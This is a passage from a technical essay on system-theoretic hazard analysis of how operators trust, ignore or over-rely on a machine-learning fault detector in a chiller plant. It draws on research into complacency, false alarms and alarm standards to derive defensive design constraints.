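Operators do not work through four beliefs at every alarm. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, argue that trust guides people's reliance on automation when complexity and unanticipated situations make a complete understanding impractical. A neural-network detector is a good example, because even the engineer who approves its threshold may be unable to explain why a particular score was high.

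Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Too much trust can lead to misuse and too little to disuse. They describe reliance as engaging or disengaging the automation but warn that this is a simplification, because reliance is often a matter of degree. For example, an operator may make rounds every two hours instead of every hour without stopping them altogether.

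Operators' trust in the detector can be low and still be well calibrated. If the detector raises 40 false alarms a month and catches one real fault a year, only one of its 481 alarms that year is real, or about 0.2 percent. An operator who expects the next alarm to be false is therefore right, and a campaign to make operators trust the detector more would worsen their calibration.

An operator's trust can also be right on average but wrong for particular kinds of fault. Lee and See therefore distinguish calibration from resolution, which is how precisely trust tracks differences in capability, and from specificity, which is whether trust attaches to a particular part of the automation or a particular time. Suppose the detector catches 19 of 20 oil faults but only 8 of 20 cases of a compressor at a critical speed. Overall it catches 27 of 40, about two-thirds. An operator who expects it to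 catch two-thirds of each kind is right on average, but underestimates it for oil faults and greatly overestimates it for critical speeds.

The operator's distrust on Tuesday was justified for last month's detector, but the supplier had since replaced the model. An analysis that records "trust in the detector" as a single entry would not show that this belief was out of date. The entry needs to state which fault it concerns, whether it is about alarms or the absence of alarms, and which version of the model the operator has in mind.

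### Three places where trust enters

In France and Thomas's model, trust can enter the analysis through what the operator notices, what the operator believes, and how much evidence the operator wants before acting. O-1 shows how each can lead to the same loss. Its source is the operator, its type is "not provided", its control action is shutting down the chiller, and its context is that the compressor is running at a critical speed. It leads to H-1, operation beyond normal limits.

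Harrington's thesis, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* (2025), supplies templates for such scenarios. It extends France's model to managers and organisations and is meant for analysts without training in human factors. The templates use Thomas's four classes of scenario. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) recommends working from the top down instead of searching backward for causes. For O-1, two of the classes concern the operator's decision, one where the feedback correctly showed the critical speed and one where it did not adequately show it. The other two cover commands that go wrong after the operator gives them. Trust matters in both of the first two classes, because an operator can dismiss a true alarm or assume all is well when the detector has missed a problem.

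Too little or too much trust in the detector can keep an operator from noticing what is happening in the plant. An operator who has stopped looking at the detector's panel because its alarms so rarely mattered will miss a correct one. Harrington has a template for this, in which a person does not expect to learn anything from one source and habitually uses others. An operator who trusts the detector too much may skip the round on which they would have read the compressor's speed at the machine, because the detector is silent. Another of Harrington's templates describes a person who skips a check because errors are rare. In both cases, the operator misses the information before forming any view of the present situation, so advice on how to interpret alarms would come too late. One constraint is that the plant must show compressor alarms on a screen that operators already have to watch for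 other work, and another is that the speed reading at the machine must remain compulsory when the detector is silent.

The operator sees the alarm, notes that the day is hot and decides that the heat caused it (B-4). This fits Harrington's template in which a person disbelieves a source because nothing corroborates it and the condition it indicates is rare. The detector's silence can also mislead the operator, through B-3 or through the belief that the detector and the screen are independent. Another of Harrington's templates covers that belief: a person thinks that two inputs rest on different data, when an error in one means an error in the other. A suitable constraint is that after any change to the model or its threshold, the plant engineer must tell each operator, before their next shift, which faults the detector now covers, which readings it shares with the screen and what is known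 about its error rate.

**How much evidence the operator wants.** The operator thinks the alarm may well be real but has a personal rule never to stop a chiller on the detector's alarm alone. They wait for a second sign, such as a rise in oil temperature, much as the driver waited for the parking computer to act. If that sign comes after the bearings are damaged, the shutdown is too late and the unsafe action becomes O-3.

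The rule may have been sensible when the operator adopted it. Harrington points out that people cannot simply delete an old script (a set response to a familiar situation) when the system changes. Even if Tuesday's operator had heard about the refit and believed it, they might have kept the habit of waiting.

A simple calculation separates this from belief. Let p be the probability that the compressor is at a critical speed, given everything the operator knows. Let C_F be the cost of stopping a healthy chiller and C_M the cost of leaving one at a critical speed. Stopping has the lower expected cost when

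p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

Suppose, using invented figures, that an unnecessary stop costs $5,000 and a wrecked compressor costs $500,000. The operator should then stop the chiller once p, the probability that the compressor is at a critical speed, exceeds about 1 percent. If one alarm in 481 is real, and every real alarm means a critical speed, p is only about 0.2 percent after an alarm alone. To reach the threshold, the odds have to rise from 1 to 480 to about 1 to 100, a factor of 4.8. A second reading would be enough if it were at least five times as likely to show a critical speed when the compressor was at one as when it was not. An operator who waits for 90 percent certainty needs the odds to rise by a factor of 4,320.

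Two operators could agree exactly on how much weight to give the alarm and still differ on how much more evidence they needed. The calculation leaves out the damage that builds up while they wait, which favours stopping earlier. This leads to another constraint: the procedure must name the evidence that is enough to stop a chiller, and the operator must be able to get it before the bearings are damaged.

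Analysts should not attribute every operator's reluctance to shut down equipment to a lack of trust in the detector. An operator who thinks highly of the detector may still demand more evidence if managers once reprimanded them for stopping a healthy chiller. Harrington treats such cases as a conflict between the person's goals and the system's, and it is then up to management to fix it.

STPA-Sec also considers an attacker, so at each of the three places analysts can ask whether the attacker could have created the weakness or only needs to know about it. An attacker who has altered the drive's critical speeds benefits if the operator ignores the panel, blames the weather or waits for a second sign, even without interfering with the detector.

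### Whether trust only renames human error

A sceptic could reply that "the operator dismissed the alarm because of low trust" explains no more than "the operator made an error". Thornberry objects that the label "human error" offers only a limited explanation of accidents. The same objection would apply to "trust" if analysts recorded it as a cause without explaining it further.

Trust does not simply follow from the detector's error rate. Monday's and Tuesday's operators had the same detector but trusted it differently because they knew different things about it. *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019), a study of automated driving, describes trust as a variable that mediates between the system's properties and the user's decision about when to use it. The sceptic could also call this middle step unnecessary, but engineers who improved the detector and left trust out of the analysis would miss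 the effect of what operators know about it.

Analysing trust separately is worthwhile if it yields a constraint that the plain process model misses. Under the *STPA Handbook*'s categories, Tuesday's dismissed alarm is correct feedback that the operator ignored, and the obvious constraint is that operators must act on every alarm. If acting means shutting down, this would produce 480 needless stops a year, each a possible case of O-2. Asking what the operator believed about the detector leads instead to a briefing after each refit, and asking what evidence they wanted leads to a stated standard for stopping. Both would cost less than hundreds of shutdowns and would not threaten the chilled water supply.

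A good analyst could reach the same constraints from the plain category by asking why the operator ignored the alarm. The extension makes an ordinary team more likely to ask. A study of a Dutch port provides a little evidence for this. Managers there use road signs to divert lorries from closed container terminals, but many drivers ignore the signs. Phillips, Rezvani and Rutten (2021), in *Modelling Driver Decisions to Improve Port Traffic Management During Critical Situations*, analysed the problem with STPA and a list of questions based on France's model. They found 92 unsafe control actions and more than 400 scenarios, from which they designed 29 measures.

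Phillips and colleagues list 22 scenarios to explain why a driver might head to a closed terminal. In some, the driver does not notice the signs, and in others the driver remembers when drivers could queue outside. None involves a driver who ignores the signs because earlier ones were wrong. That explanation appears only when they try a second set of questions, based on a different theory of how people think and act.

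This partly supports the sceptic. General questions about an operator's beliefs did not bring out the signs' record of errors, which is the closest thing in that case to a history of false alarms. The case also suggests fixing this by asking about that record directly. The evidence is weak, because the same team used both sets of questions on the same problem and finished one analysis before it began the other. Phillips and colleagues also do not report that the added explanation led to a new measure.

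Another reply to the view is that designers should make the operator's beliefs matter less. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, applied this approach to a robot that holds patients in position for breast X-rays. They found that many hazards came from bad timing or from people misreading the system's state, and they wrote requirements that rely less on people acting at the right time or interpreting the system correctly. In their design, for example, the robot cannot move until the system has verified the patient's posture and the radiographer has approved.

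This reply is right for O-1, since a separate device that stops the motor would protect the compressor better than any of the constraints above. O-1 is a useful example because it is simple, but the analysis of beliefs matters more for faults that no fixed rule covers. Only measurement can show whether real operators notice, believe and wait as these scenarios assume.

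## When operators treat a silent detector as proof of normal operation

A well-tuned detector is silent on most shifts, and on nearly all of those shifts nothing is wrong. Operators who take silence as a sign that nothing is wrong are therefore usually right, so they and their managers have little reason to question the habit. The scenario below is hypothetical and has no published source. In it, every reading on the screen is true, but the operator concludes too much from an empty alarm panel.

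### A quiet night in the chiller plant

An attacker has altered the critical speeds stored in the compressor's drive, as in the first of Khan and Madnick's published scenarios, so the drive no longer skips the real ones. Shortly after 1 a.m., the cooling load falls, the chiller controller requests a lower speed, and the compressor settles at one of these critical speeds. The learned detector receives the true speed but raises no alarm, because it cannot distinguish this compressor from one that is starting up.

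The operator is alone and is bringing a boiler on line for the morning. At two o'clock the operator is due to make a round of the chillers, which involves standing beside the compressor, feeling the vibration and comparing the speed with a printed list. But the detector has been silent all night, so the operator skips the round and stays with the boiler. At ten to three a conventional alarm for high oil temperature goes off. The operator stops the chiller within two minutes, but the shutdown comes too late (O-3) because the resonance has already damaged the bearings.

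| What the operator believes | What is true | Missing constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The drive skips critical speeds | The attacker has changed the stored speeds | The drive must not accept such changes over the network |
| The detector would catch anything wrong with the compressor | It takes no account of how long a speed lasts | The supplier must test the detector against every hazard in the analysis and list those it cannot detect |
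| No alarm means the compressor is within its limits | The compressor is at a critical speed | The operator must confirm the compressor's state from something other than the detector's output |
| A silent detector can stand in for the round | Only the round covers this fault | The procedure must require the round whether or not there has been an alarm |
| Skipping one round on a busy night does no harm | The damage happens between two rounds | Management must provide someone to make the round when the operator cannot leave the control room |

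The first constraint comes from Khan and Madnick, and the rest come from the constructed scenario. The fourth will fail without the fifth, because it would require one person to be in two places at once and people would soon stop following it. A status light would not have helped, since the operator already believes, correctly, that the detector is running.

The gap in coverage extends beyond critical speeds. Khan and Madnick (2022), in *Protecting Chiller Systems from Cyberattack Using a Systems Thinking Approach*, revised their analysis to add an unsafe action in which the compressor's speed swings between its upper and lower limits. They cite a recent case in which loading and unloading the chilled water pumps destroyed a 300-ton chiller in a commercial building. Each command in such a sequence may be ordinary, but repeating it causes the harm. They also recommend power meters on the compressor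 as an independent check on its sensors. A meter could expose a falsified speed, but it would help little here because the displayed speed is accurate.

The same analysis contains the closest published counterpart to the silent-detector scenario. An operator downloads a malicious file onto the control system, partly because, as Khan and Madnick suggest in their list of causes, the operator believes the plant's IT controls would have blocked such a file. This operator also takes the absence of a warning to mean that there is no danger. Khan and Madnick add that night shifts tend to have less oversight. In one case they studied, night-shift operators had put films, music and games from suspicious sites on the control system to relieve boredom.

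### How much evidence silence provides

Bayes' rule gives the chance that an attack is under way after a shift with no alarm. The figures here are illustrative. Suppose that an attack occurs in one shift in 1,000, and that the detector raises a false alarm in 5 percent of normal shifts and misses 10 percent of attacks. With three shifts a day, this detector raises four or five false alarms a month, far fewer than the one that raises forty.

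P(attack | silence) = (0.001 × 0.10) / (0.001 × 0.10 + 0.999 × 0.95) ≈ 0.0001

Out of 100,000 shifts, 100 contain an attack, and the detector is silent in 10 of them. The other 99,900 are normal, and it is silent in 94,905 of those. About one silent shift in 9,500 therefore contains an attack, compared with one in 1,000 of all shifts, so an operator who relaxes a little when the detector is silent is responding to real evidence.

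Now suppose that the attacker can act in a way that raises the miss chance to 0.95. The detector is then silent in 95 of the 100 attacks, and the calculation becomes:

P(attack | silence) = (0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.95) = 0.001

In the second case, a silent shift leaves the chance of an attack unchanged, because silence is equally likely with and without an attack. Silence multiplies the odds of an attack by the chance of a miss divided by the chance of silence on a normal shift. That ratio is about 0.105 in the first case and 1 in the second. If the chance of a miss rose above 0.95, silence would be slight evidence of an attack.

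Operators won't know which kind of attacker they face. If a fifth of attacks have the higher miss chance and the rest have the lower one, the average miss chance is 0.27, and the chance that an attack is under way when the detector is silent is about 0.00028. That is nearly three times what an operator would calculate from the supplier's figure of 10 percent.

A plant can count false alarms from its own records, but it cannot measure how often the detector would miss attacks that the plant has never experienced. Suppliers can estimate this rate from test faults, but attackers have no reason to make their attacks resemble those faults. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also makes silence weaker evidence of normal operation. If false alarms fall to 1 percent of normal shifts and misses rise to 30 percent, the chance that an attack is under way when the detector is silent is about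 0.0003, three times the original figure.

### Experiments on complacency

Psychologists call it complacency when people check automation too little because it usually works. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiments. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every 10 minutes for others.

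After about 20 minutes, people using the routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people using the one with variable reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. Both results are relevant to the night shift in the chiller plant, because a plant would normally want its detector to perform at a constant level, and the operator had to start a boiler as well as monitor the detector.

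Later work tested more reliable automation. *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) describes an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo in which participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand in three sessions of about 100 minutes. A support system detected 87, 98 or 99.7 percent of failures on the displays. Participants monitored the task less well as the system's reliability increased, and with the most reliable systems they caught fewer of the misses and took longer to do so. Extra time with the system did not help. This is unsurprising at 99.7 percent, because the system would miss only three in 1,000 failures, leaving an operator almost no misses to learn from.

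The evidence is mixed. Onnasch and colleagues list several studies in which people adjusted their monitoring almost optimally to the automation's reliability. In their own experiment, 65 engineering students ran a flight simulation with three tasks, including watching engine gauges. One group had no alarms, and the other four had alarms that missed five, four, two or one of every 16 failures. The researchers also tracked eye movements, and analysed silent periods and alarms separately to distinguish reliance on silence from compliance with alarms.

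All four groups with alarms did better at the monitoring task than the group without one, and the most reliable alarm gave the best results. The group with the least reliable alarm had to watch the gauges more closely to get its benefit, and did relatively worse at another task. People can compensate for a detector that misses a lot, but this leaves them less attention for other things, which in a control room might include the boiler.

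In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey report complacency in experts as well as novices and conclude that simple practice cannot overcome it. They also conclude that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, in which people who use an imperfect aid fail to act when they should or act when they shouldn't. This bias affects teams as well as individuals, which weakens the case for adding a second person to the night shift unless that person walks to the compressor to check it. A second person looking at the same silent panel may add very little.

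In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied automation's first failure after a run of correct performance. They linked missing advice to complacency and incorrect advice to automation bias. Which of these a detector's miss produces depends on the display design, because a miss resembles missing advice if the panel stays blank but is incorrect advice if the panel displays "no abnormality found".

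None of the experiments described here used a learned detector in a working plant. Their sessions lasted minutes or hours, and most participants saw failures far more often than a chiller operator sees an attack. The results make it likely that operators will do less checking of their own when a detector is almost always right, especially when they are busy, but they cannot show how many rounds an operator would skip after a year in which the detector had no known misses.

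### When checking less is rational

There is a good argument that these operators are doing nothing wrong, because attention is limited and checking a reliable detector as often as an unreliable one would waste it. Onnasch and colleagues argue that, since the automation in experiments is there to share the task, researchers should count what the person and the automation catch together. They cite Wickens and Dixon's meta-analysis of 22 studies, which found that joint performance rose steadily with the automation's reliability, even though people themselves may have missed more. Below a reliability of about 70 percent, people did worse with the automation than without it.

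A missed failure does not prove complacency, because an operator who checks a gauge at the best possible rate will still sometimes be looking elsewhere when it fails. Moray and Inagaki therefore argued for judging operators mainly by how they allocate their attention. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts this by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation. In that model, the best checking rate does not depend on how reliable the automation is. When applied to earlier experimental data, the model gave higher penalties to the monitoring of participants whose automation had constant, high reliability. This counts against the defence that those participants were monitoring well, although a model with different penalties could well give a different answer.

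Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chiller operator's round costs $100 in lost attention to other work, that an attack would wreck a $500,000 compressor, and that the round would always reveal the attack in time. The round is worth making if the chance of an attack exceeds 100/500,000, or 0.0002. Before accounting for the detector's silence, the chance is 0.001 and the round saves $500 on average. After silence from a detector that misses 10 percent of attacks, the expected saving drops to about $53. That is less than the $100 cost of the round, so on these figures the operator who stayed with the boiler made the right choice.

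If an attacker has raised the miss chance to 0.95, the expected saving is $500 again and skipping the round is a mistake. If more than about 11 percent of attacks have this higher miss chance, the round is worth its cost even when the detector is silent. Nobody at the plant knows the true share, and an operator who relies on the supplier's 10 percent miss chance is in effect assuming that the share is zero.

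An adaptive attacker also undermines the defence by choosing when to attack. The operator's calculation treats each shift as equally dangerous. Ordinary faults may come close to this, because when a worn bearing fails does not depend on whether the operator is likely to check it. But an attacker who knows that operators skip rounds when the detector is silent and they are busy can wait for such a shift. The chance of an attack is then highest on the shifts when the operator judges a check least worthwhile.

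Experience won't correct the error either. Suppose none of the last 1,000 shifts contained an attack and the detector was silent on 950 of them. This record supports the estimate of a 5 percent false-alarm rate but contains no information about missed attacks. A detector that missed every attack would have produced the same record. The operator may still grow more confident, because each quiet shift ends well.

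For some hazards, a detector's silence is a good reason to check less often. One example is a gradual oil fault, if the supplier has tested the detector on such faults and an attacker could not easily cause one in a form the tests left out. For hazards that an attacker can cause deliberately, the plant should set the frequency of checks as though silence carried no information. This fits STPA's worst-case definition of a hazard. It also leads to the constraint that nobody may reduce a check because of the detector unless the analysis covers that particular hazard.

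### Alarms that a model learns to expect

In the night-shift scenario, no alarm went off until the damage was done. Machine learning can also leave operators with a silent detector by removing alarms that did go off. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, commissioned the Norwegian institute IFE to develop such a system for nuclear control rooms. It was meant to reduce the number of alarms operators face when a reactor trips (shuts down suddenly). In an older control room, they may face 20 to 30 alarms spread over 12 control boards. A digital control room can show 150 to 200 on a single screen, with the few that explain the trip somewhere in the list.

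Many of those alarms are normal consequences of the trip. A state-based alarm system detects the plant's state, hides the alarms expected in that state and leaves the unexpected ones visible. Today an operator or instructor has to run through scenarios and record by hand which alarms to suppress. *Report for 2.2.1 Task 5* (Langstrand, Nguyen and McDonald, 2019) describes an attempt to train a model to learn this from simulator data instead.

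Their first prototype used 11 runs of a simulated pressurised-water reactor. The researchers started with three runs at full power so that a model could learn which alarms occur in normal operation. They then included runs with a manual trip, so that the model would learn to expect the alarms that follow a trip, and kept runs with added faults for testing. In one of their two approaches, the model estimates from the plant's readings which alarms should be on, and any difference from the actual alarms counts as unexpected.

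This filter works only if the model predicts alarms badly when something is wrong. Alarms depend on the plant's readings, so a model that learned this relation perfectly, for faults as well as normal operation, could predict every alarm, and none would count as unexpected. Engineers therefore have to keep faults out of the training data, as they do for a detector.

The next version, described by Langstrand, McDonald and Nguyen (2020) in *Report for 2.2.1 Task 5*, drew on 20 simulator runs. It takes ten seconds of data from 655 plant signals and predicts the state of 751 alarms, with 0 for off and 1 for on. The software subtracts each prediction from the alarm's actual state and treats the alarm as unexpected if the difference exceeds 0.8. An active alarm with a prediction of 0.1 is unexpected because the difference is 0.9, but a prediction of only 0.2 is enough for the software to treat the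 alarm as expected.

In a test with a reactor coolant leak, the model flagged 36 of 105 alarms as unexpected. Seven of these were among the first 50 alarms, and they pointed to the cause of the trip. In another test, the simulated plant was shutting down normally when the researchers introduced a steam line break. The number of alarms rose from 41 to 89, and the model flagged 46 more as unexpected. It classed one of the new alarms as expected because the same alarm had appeared earlier in the shutdown.

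Losing one alarm among so many would hardly have hidden a steam-line break. The same mistake would matter more for a fault that produces only one or two alarms. A filter that has learned to classify an alarm as normal in a certain state will also hide that alarm when a real fault causes it in that state.

In another constructed case, the chiller plant buys such a filter. Low oil pressure sets off an alarm for a few seconds whenever a chiller starts, so the filter learns to suppress that alarm. Then an attacker interferes with the oil supply, and the pressure stays low after a chiller starts. The conventional alarm works correctly, but the filter hides it. The operator sees no alarm on the list, takes this to mean that the start-up is normal and lets the compressor run. Khan and Madnick note that oil at the wrong temperature or pressure can destroy a compressor in a few minutes.

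In the night-shift scenario, the operator thought the detector would have caught the fault, whereas here a simple device has caught it and the operator wrongly believes that an empty list means no alarm is active. Better detection would not help. The filter needs a time limit, so that an alarm expected for ten seconds appears if it lasts for eleven, and the analysis must identify alarms that the filter may never suppress. Designers could also use the subtraction to find missing alarms. If the model predicts an alarm that does not appear, the difference is close to −1, which could reveal that somebody has disabled the alarm.

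Two former licensed operators of the plant the simulator is modelled on reviewed the 2020 results. They would not say whether the model had suppressed the right alarms, because the report lacked the detail they needed to judge. The project had planned to compare the model with a state-based system built by a human expert, but the pandemic and trouble with access to the simulator prevented this. The model cut the number of alarms from 105 to 36, but it is still unclear whether it should have suppressed all the alarms it removed.

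The reviewers also recommended sending the plant's data along two separate paths, one to the normal display, which would still show everything, and the other to the model and its own screen. Langstrand and colleagues had already shown the full and filtered lists side by side in their tests. Keeping the full list is a sound constraint because the operator can still find an alarm that was wrongly suppressed. But operators found that list too long to read, and the experiments on complacency suggest that they will consult it less as they come to trust the filter.

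## When operators stop acting on a noisy detector

Operators usually come to ignore a noisy detector gradually. They respond to its alarms a little later each week because the last dozen were false, and eventually they clear them without looking at the machine. The scenario below is hypothetical and is not taken from a published hazard analysis, although one policy brief describes an attacker who would want it to happen.

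### A hot month at the chiller plant

The supplier trained the detector on spring readings. In July a heat wave pushes the refrigerant pressures above anything in that data, and the detector starts raising several alarms a day. For the first week the operators check the chiller every time and find nothing wrong. In the second week they finish what they are doing before they check. In the third, someone turns the sound off because it keeps interrupting calls to the boiler house. By the end of the month the operators acknowledge the alarms from their desks and routinely log the cause as "heat".

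During a hot August, an attacker starts driving the compressor's speed up and down between its limits, the unsafe action that Khan and Madnick added to their analysis in 2022. No single reading passes its fixed limit, so the conventional alarms stay off. But the refrigerant pressures lag behind the speed, which makes the readings inconsistent with each other, and after four minutes the learned detector correctly raises an alarm. Because the sound is off, nobody notices the alarm for 25 minutes. The operator then sees it in the list, assumes the heat caused it and acknowledges it. The detector does not repeat acknowledged alarms, and the speed keeps swinging until the compressor fails.

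This adds an entry to the operator's unsafe control actions:

- **O-4:** The operator does not shut down the chiller while its compressor speed swings repeatedly between its limits [H-1].

With the sound on, the operator would have looked at the screen 25 minutes sooner but still blamed the weather. A rule on who may mute the alarm, and for how long, therefore helps only if something also changes what operators conclude from the alarm. The detector could repeat the alarm while the score stays high, which would give operators a second chance, but in July this would have added to the noise.

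An attacker could also cause false alarms, as the heat wave did. Cary and Cebul (2020), in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describe research in which small disturbances to a plant's data made a learned detector raise many false alarms while the industrial process continued unchanged. They expect defenders to respond by making the detector less sensitive or ignoring it, and they say an attacker could exploit this desensitisation. The human response is their forecast, and they cite no case in which operators at a real plant reacted this way.

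Their forecast about sensitivity involves a different controller. In the chiller plant, the plant engineer approves the threshold, and an engineer who hears about forty false alarms a month has good reason to raise it. That gives an unsafe control action of its own:

- **E-1:** The plant engineer raises the detector's threshold while the extra alarms come from tampered readings [H-1].

After E-1, the detector raises fewer alarms and misses more. Operators who had learned to ignore its alarms may start to treat the absence of an alarm as a sign that nothing is wrong. The constraint is that before anyone raises the threshold because of false alarms, the engineer must take a sample of those alarms and compare the readings behind them with measurements that do not pass through the plant network.

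### Why almost every alarm is false

At the rate used earlier, with a score every minute and one normal score in 1,000 above the threshold, the operators get about 526 false alarms in a year of 525,600 minutes. Suppose that the plant suffers one attack a year and the detector catches 90 percent of attacks. The share of alarms that are true is then

0.9 / (0.9 + 525.6) ≈ 0.0017

or about 0.17 percent. A supplier could truthfully say that this detector is right about 99.9 percent of normal minutes. Its alarms are nearly all false because normal minutes vastly outnumber attacks.

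Most plants probably face fewer than one attack a year, which makes the share of true alarms even smaller. With one attack in ten years, only about 0.017 percent of alarms are true.

The calculation counts every crossing of the threshold as a separate alarm. In practice, crossings come in runs because the conditions that cause them, such as a hot afternoon, last for hours. If the average run lasted five minutes and the software showed each run as one alarm, the operators would get about 105 false alarms a year, and 0.85 percent of alarms would be true. Operators would have far fewer alarms to handle, but almost all would still be false.

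### A tolerable load of unbelievable alarms

Two widely used guides help plants judge whether their operators get too many alarms. EEMUA 191, from a British association of engineering users, rates an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes (144 a day) in steady operation as very likely to be acceptable. ISA-18.2, an American standard, lists about 150 alarms a day for each operator as acceptable and about 300 as the most an operator can manage.

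The detector raises 526 false alarms a year, or 1.4 a day. That is 1 percent of the EEMUA figure, so an audit of alarm load would not flag the detector.

A detector can raise few enough alarms for an operator to handle and still raise too many false ones to be credible. In *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026) tested a learned detector on data from a small working water-treatment plant built as a testbed for security research. When they applied a model fitted to 2015 data to readings from 2017, it raised three or four false alarms an hour, which they consider impractical for a real plant. Yet even four an hour is within the EEMUA figure of one alarm every ten minutes, if the operator has no other alarms. They also cite a view that even one false alarm every six months can be too many for industry, a limit about 26,000 times stricter than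 the EEMUA figure.

The load guides deal with a different danger, which is that operators get too many alarms to read in a few minutes. At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before an explosion in July 1994. Cary and Cebul mention a similar problem at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where many simultaneous alarms made it harder for operators to understand what was happening. The chiller operators, by contrast, had plenty of time to read their alarms but stopped believing them over several weeks. A plant therefore needs to track the share of the detector's alarms that turned out to be real, as well as the daily count.

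### How people respond to unreliable alarms

In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave people alarms of differing reliability while they worked on another task. About nine in ten people matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability. If they expected three-quarters of the alarms to be true, they answered roughly three-quarters of them. Most of the others answered nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

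Chiller operators who matched in this way would answer about one of the detector's 526 alarms a year, and that alarm would almost certainly be false. This extrapolates far beyond the experiment, in which true alarms were common. But it suggests that a detector with this record can become useless even when its operators are diligent and well trained.

Matching is also a poor strategy. If all alarms look alike, they are equally worth answering, so the operator should answer all of them or none. Which is better depends on whether answering means shutting the chiller down or checking it. With the invented costs used earlier, a wrecked compressor costs $500,000. Each alarm has a 0.17 percent chance of being true, so ignoring it costs about $855 on average. That is far less than the $5,000 cost of an unnecessary stop, but far more than the $100 cost of a check at the machine. The operators should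 have checked the machine every time, even in the fourth week of July.

The answer depends on how often attacks happen, which nobody at the plant knows. With one attack in ten years, ignoring an alarm costs about $86 on average, so a $100 check is no longer worth it.

False alarms may also do more harm than misses. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 people track a target while monitoring a system with an imperfect aid. An aid prone to misses appeared to affect only reliance on silence. An aid prone to false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance on silence, and hurt overall performance more. The loss of reliance could partly protect the chiller, because an operator who no longer trusts the detector may go back to watching the compressor's speed on the screen. The plant would then have paid for a detector that frees none of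 the operator's attention.

Ignoring alarms has the immediate benefit of freeing operators for their other work. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, asked student pilots to do a tracking task, similar to controlling an aircraft, while watching for conflicts with other traffic. As false alarms became more common, the pilots complied with the alerts less and did better at the tracking task. Similarly, a control-room operator who stops walking to the chiller to check alarms gets the boiler on line sooner.

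Wickens and Dixon's meta-analysis found that people did worse with automation than without it when its reliability fell below about 70 percent. That threshold is hard to apply to the chiller detector, which is right in 99.9 percent of minutes even though only 0.17 percent of its alarms are true. The experiments kept true events common enough for participants to meet several in a session, so the two measures could not differ as much as they do in a plant. A supplier who quotes the 70 percent figure should say by which measure the detector meets it.

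### Controllers who did not cry wolf

The best evidence against the cry-wolf effect comes from people at work. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined radar and alert data for 495 warnings that two aircraft were on course to come too close. Forty-five percent of the warnings were false, with the share ranging from 28 to 58 percent. If people learn from false alerts to ignore true ones, controllers at the centres with the most false alerts should have responded late, or not at all, to true alerts more often.

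Air traffic control centres with higher false-alert rates had more alerts without a response, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true ones or that responses came later. The companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, which covers five facilities and gives slightly different totals, adds that a higher false-alert rate was not associated with more cases of aircraft coming too close. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. Wickens and colleagues conclude that the alert software's logic needs no substantial change.

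This result seriously challenges any simple rule that false alarms cause neglect. But the controllers differed from the chiller operators in two ways that probably explain it. More than half of their alerts were true, compared with one in 585 for the chiller detector. They were also already watching the aircraft on radar for conflicts, so they could judge an alert without trusting it. An operator whose detector combines thirty readings into one score can't see at a glance what it has detected. When a conflict was hard to visualise, the controllers relied more on the alert system and complied with it less, which also suggests that being able to see the conflict mattered.

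Other studies of air traffic control found higher rates of unwanted alerts. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 percent of conflict alerts and 91 percent of low-altitude warnings in en-route centres were nuisances. Their estimates draw partly on whether and when controllers responded. That is reasonable for measuring nuisance, but a true alert that a controller wrongly ignored could be counted as a nuisance, so the estimates are a poor test of the cry-wolf effect.

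The closest match to the chiller detector is an air traffic system in West Africa. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from 11 months and judged 313 of them false. The paper discusses how so many false alerts might lead controllers to disregard alerts, especially if different alarms share a sound. A study of how those controllers responded to the two genuine alerts would be more relevant to the chiller plant than anything from the American centres, though two alerts are far too few to show whether the controllers had stopped acting on them.

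### Security analysts and the meaning of "false"

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners in security operations centres, the teams that monitor organisations' computer networks, and interviewed 21 from seven such centres. Fourteen of the 20 survey respondents agreed that their tools frequently raise false alarms. One lead analyst said 99 percent of his centre's alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them."

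The interviews showed that most of this 99 percent were what one analyst called benign triggers, in which the tool correctly detects its target condition but the cause is legitimate. Analysts distinguished these from false alarms, which have no security-related event behind them. One customer sold a piece of furniture whose name contained the words "drop table", which is also a database command that attackers use. Every sale set off an alarm for an attack on the database, and the analysts could not turn the rule off. At another centre, analysts investigated a surge of strange network traffic before learning that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling anyone.

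The July alarms in the chiller plant are benign triggers, because the detector correctly flagged pressures outside anything in its training data. A false alarm in the narrower sense is a random crossing of the threshold on an ordinary day. The two need different remedies. Raising the threshold reduces random crossings but causes more misses, whereas data from a hot summer, or a note that a pump is under repair, could remove benign triggers without making the detector less sensitive to everything else.

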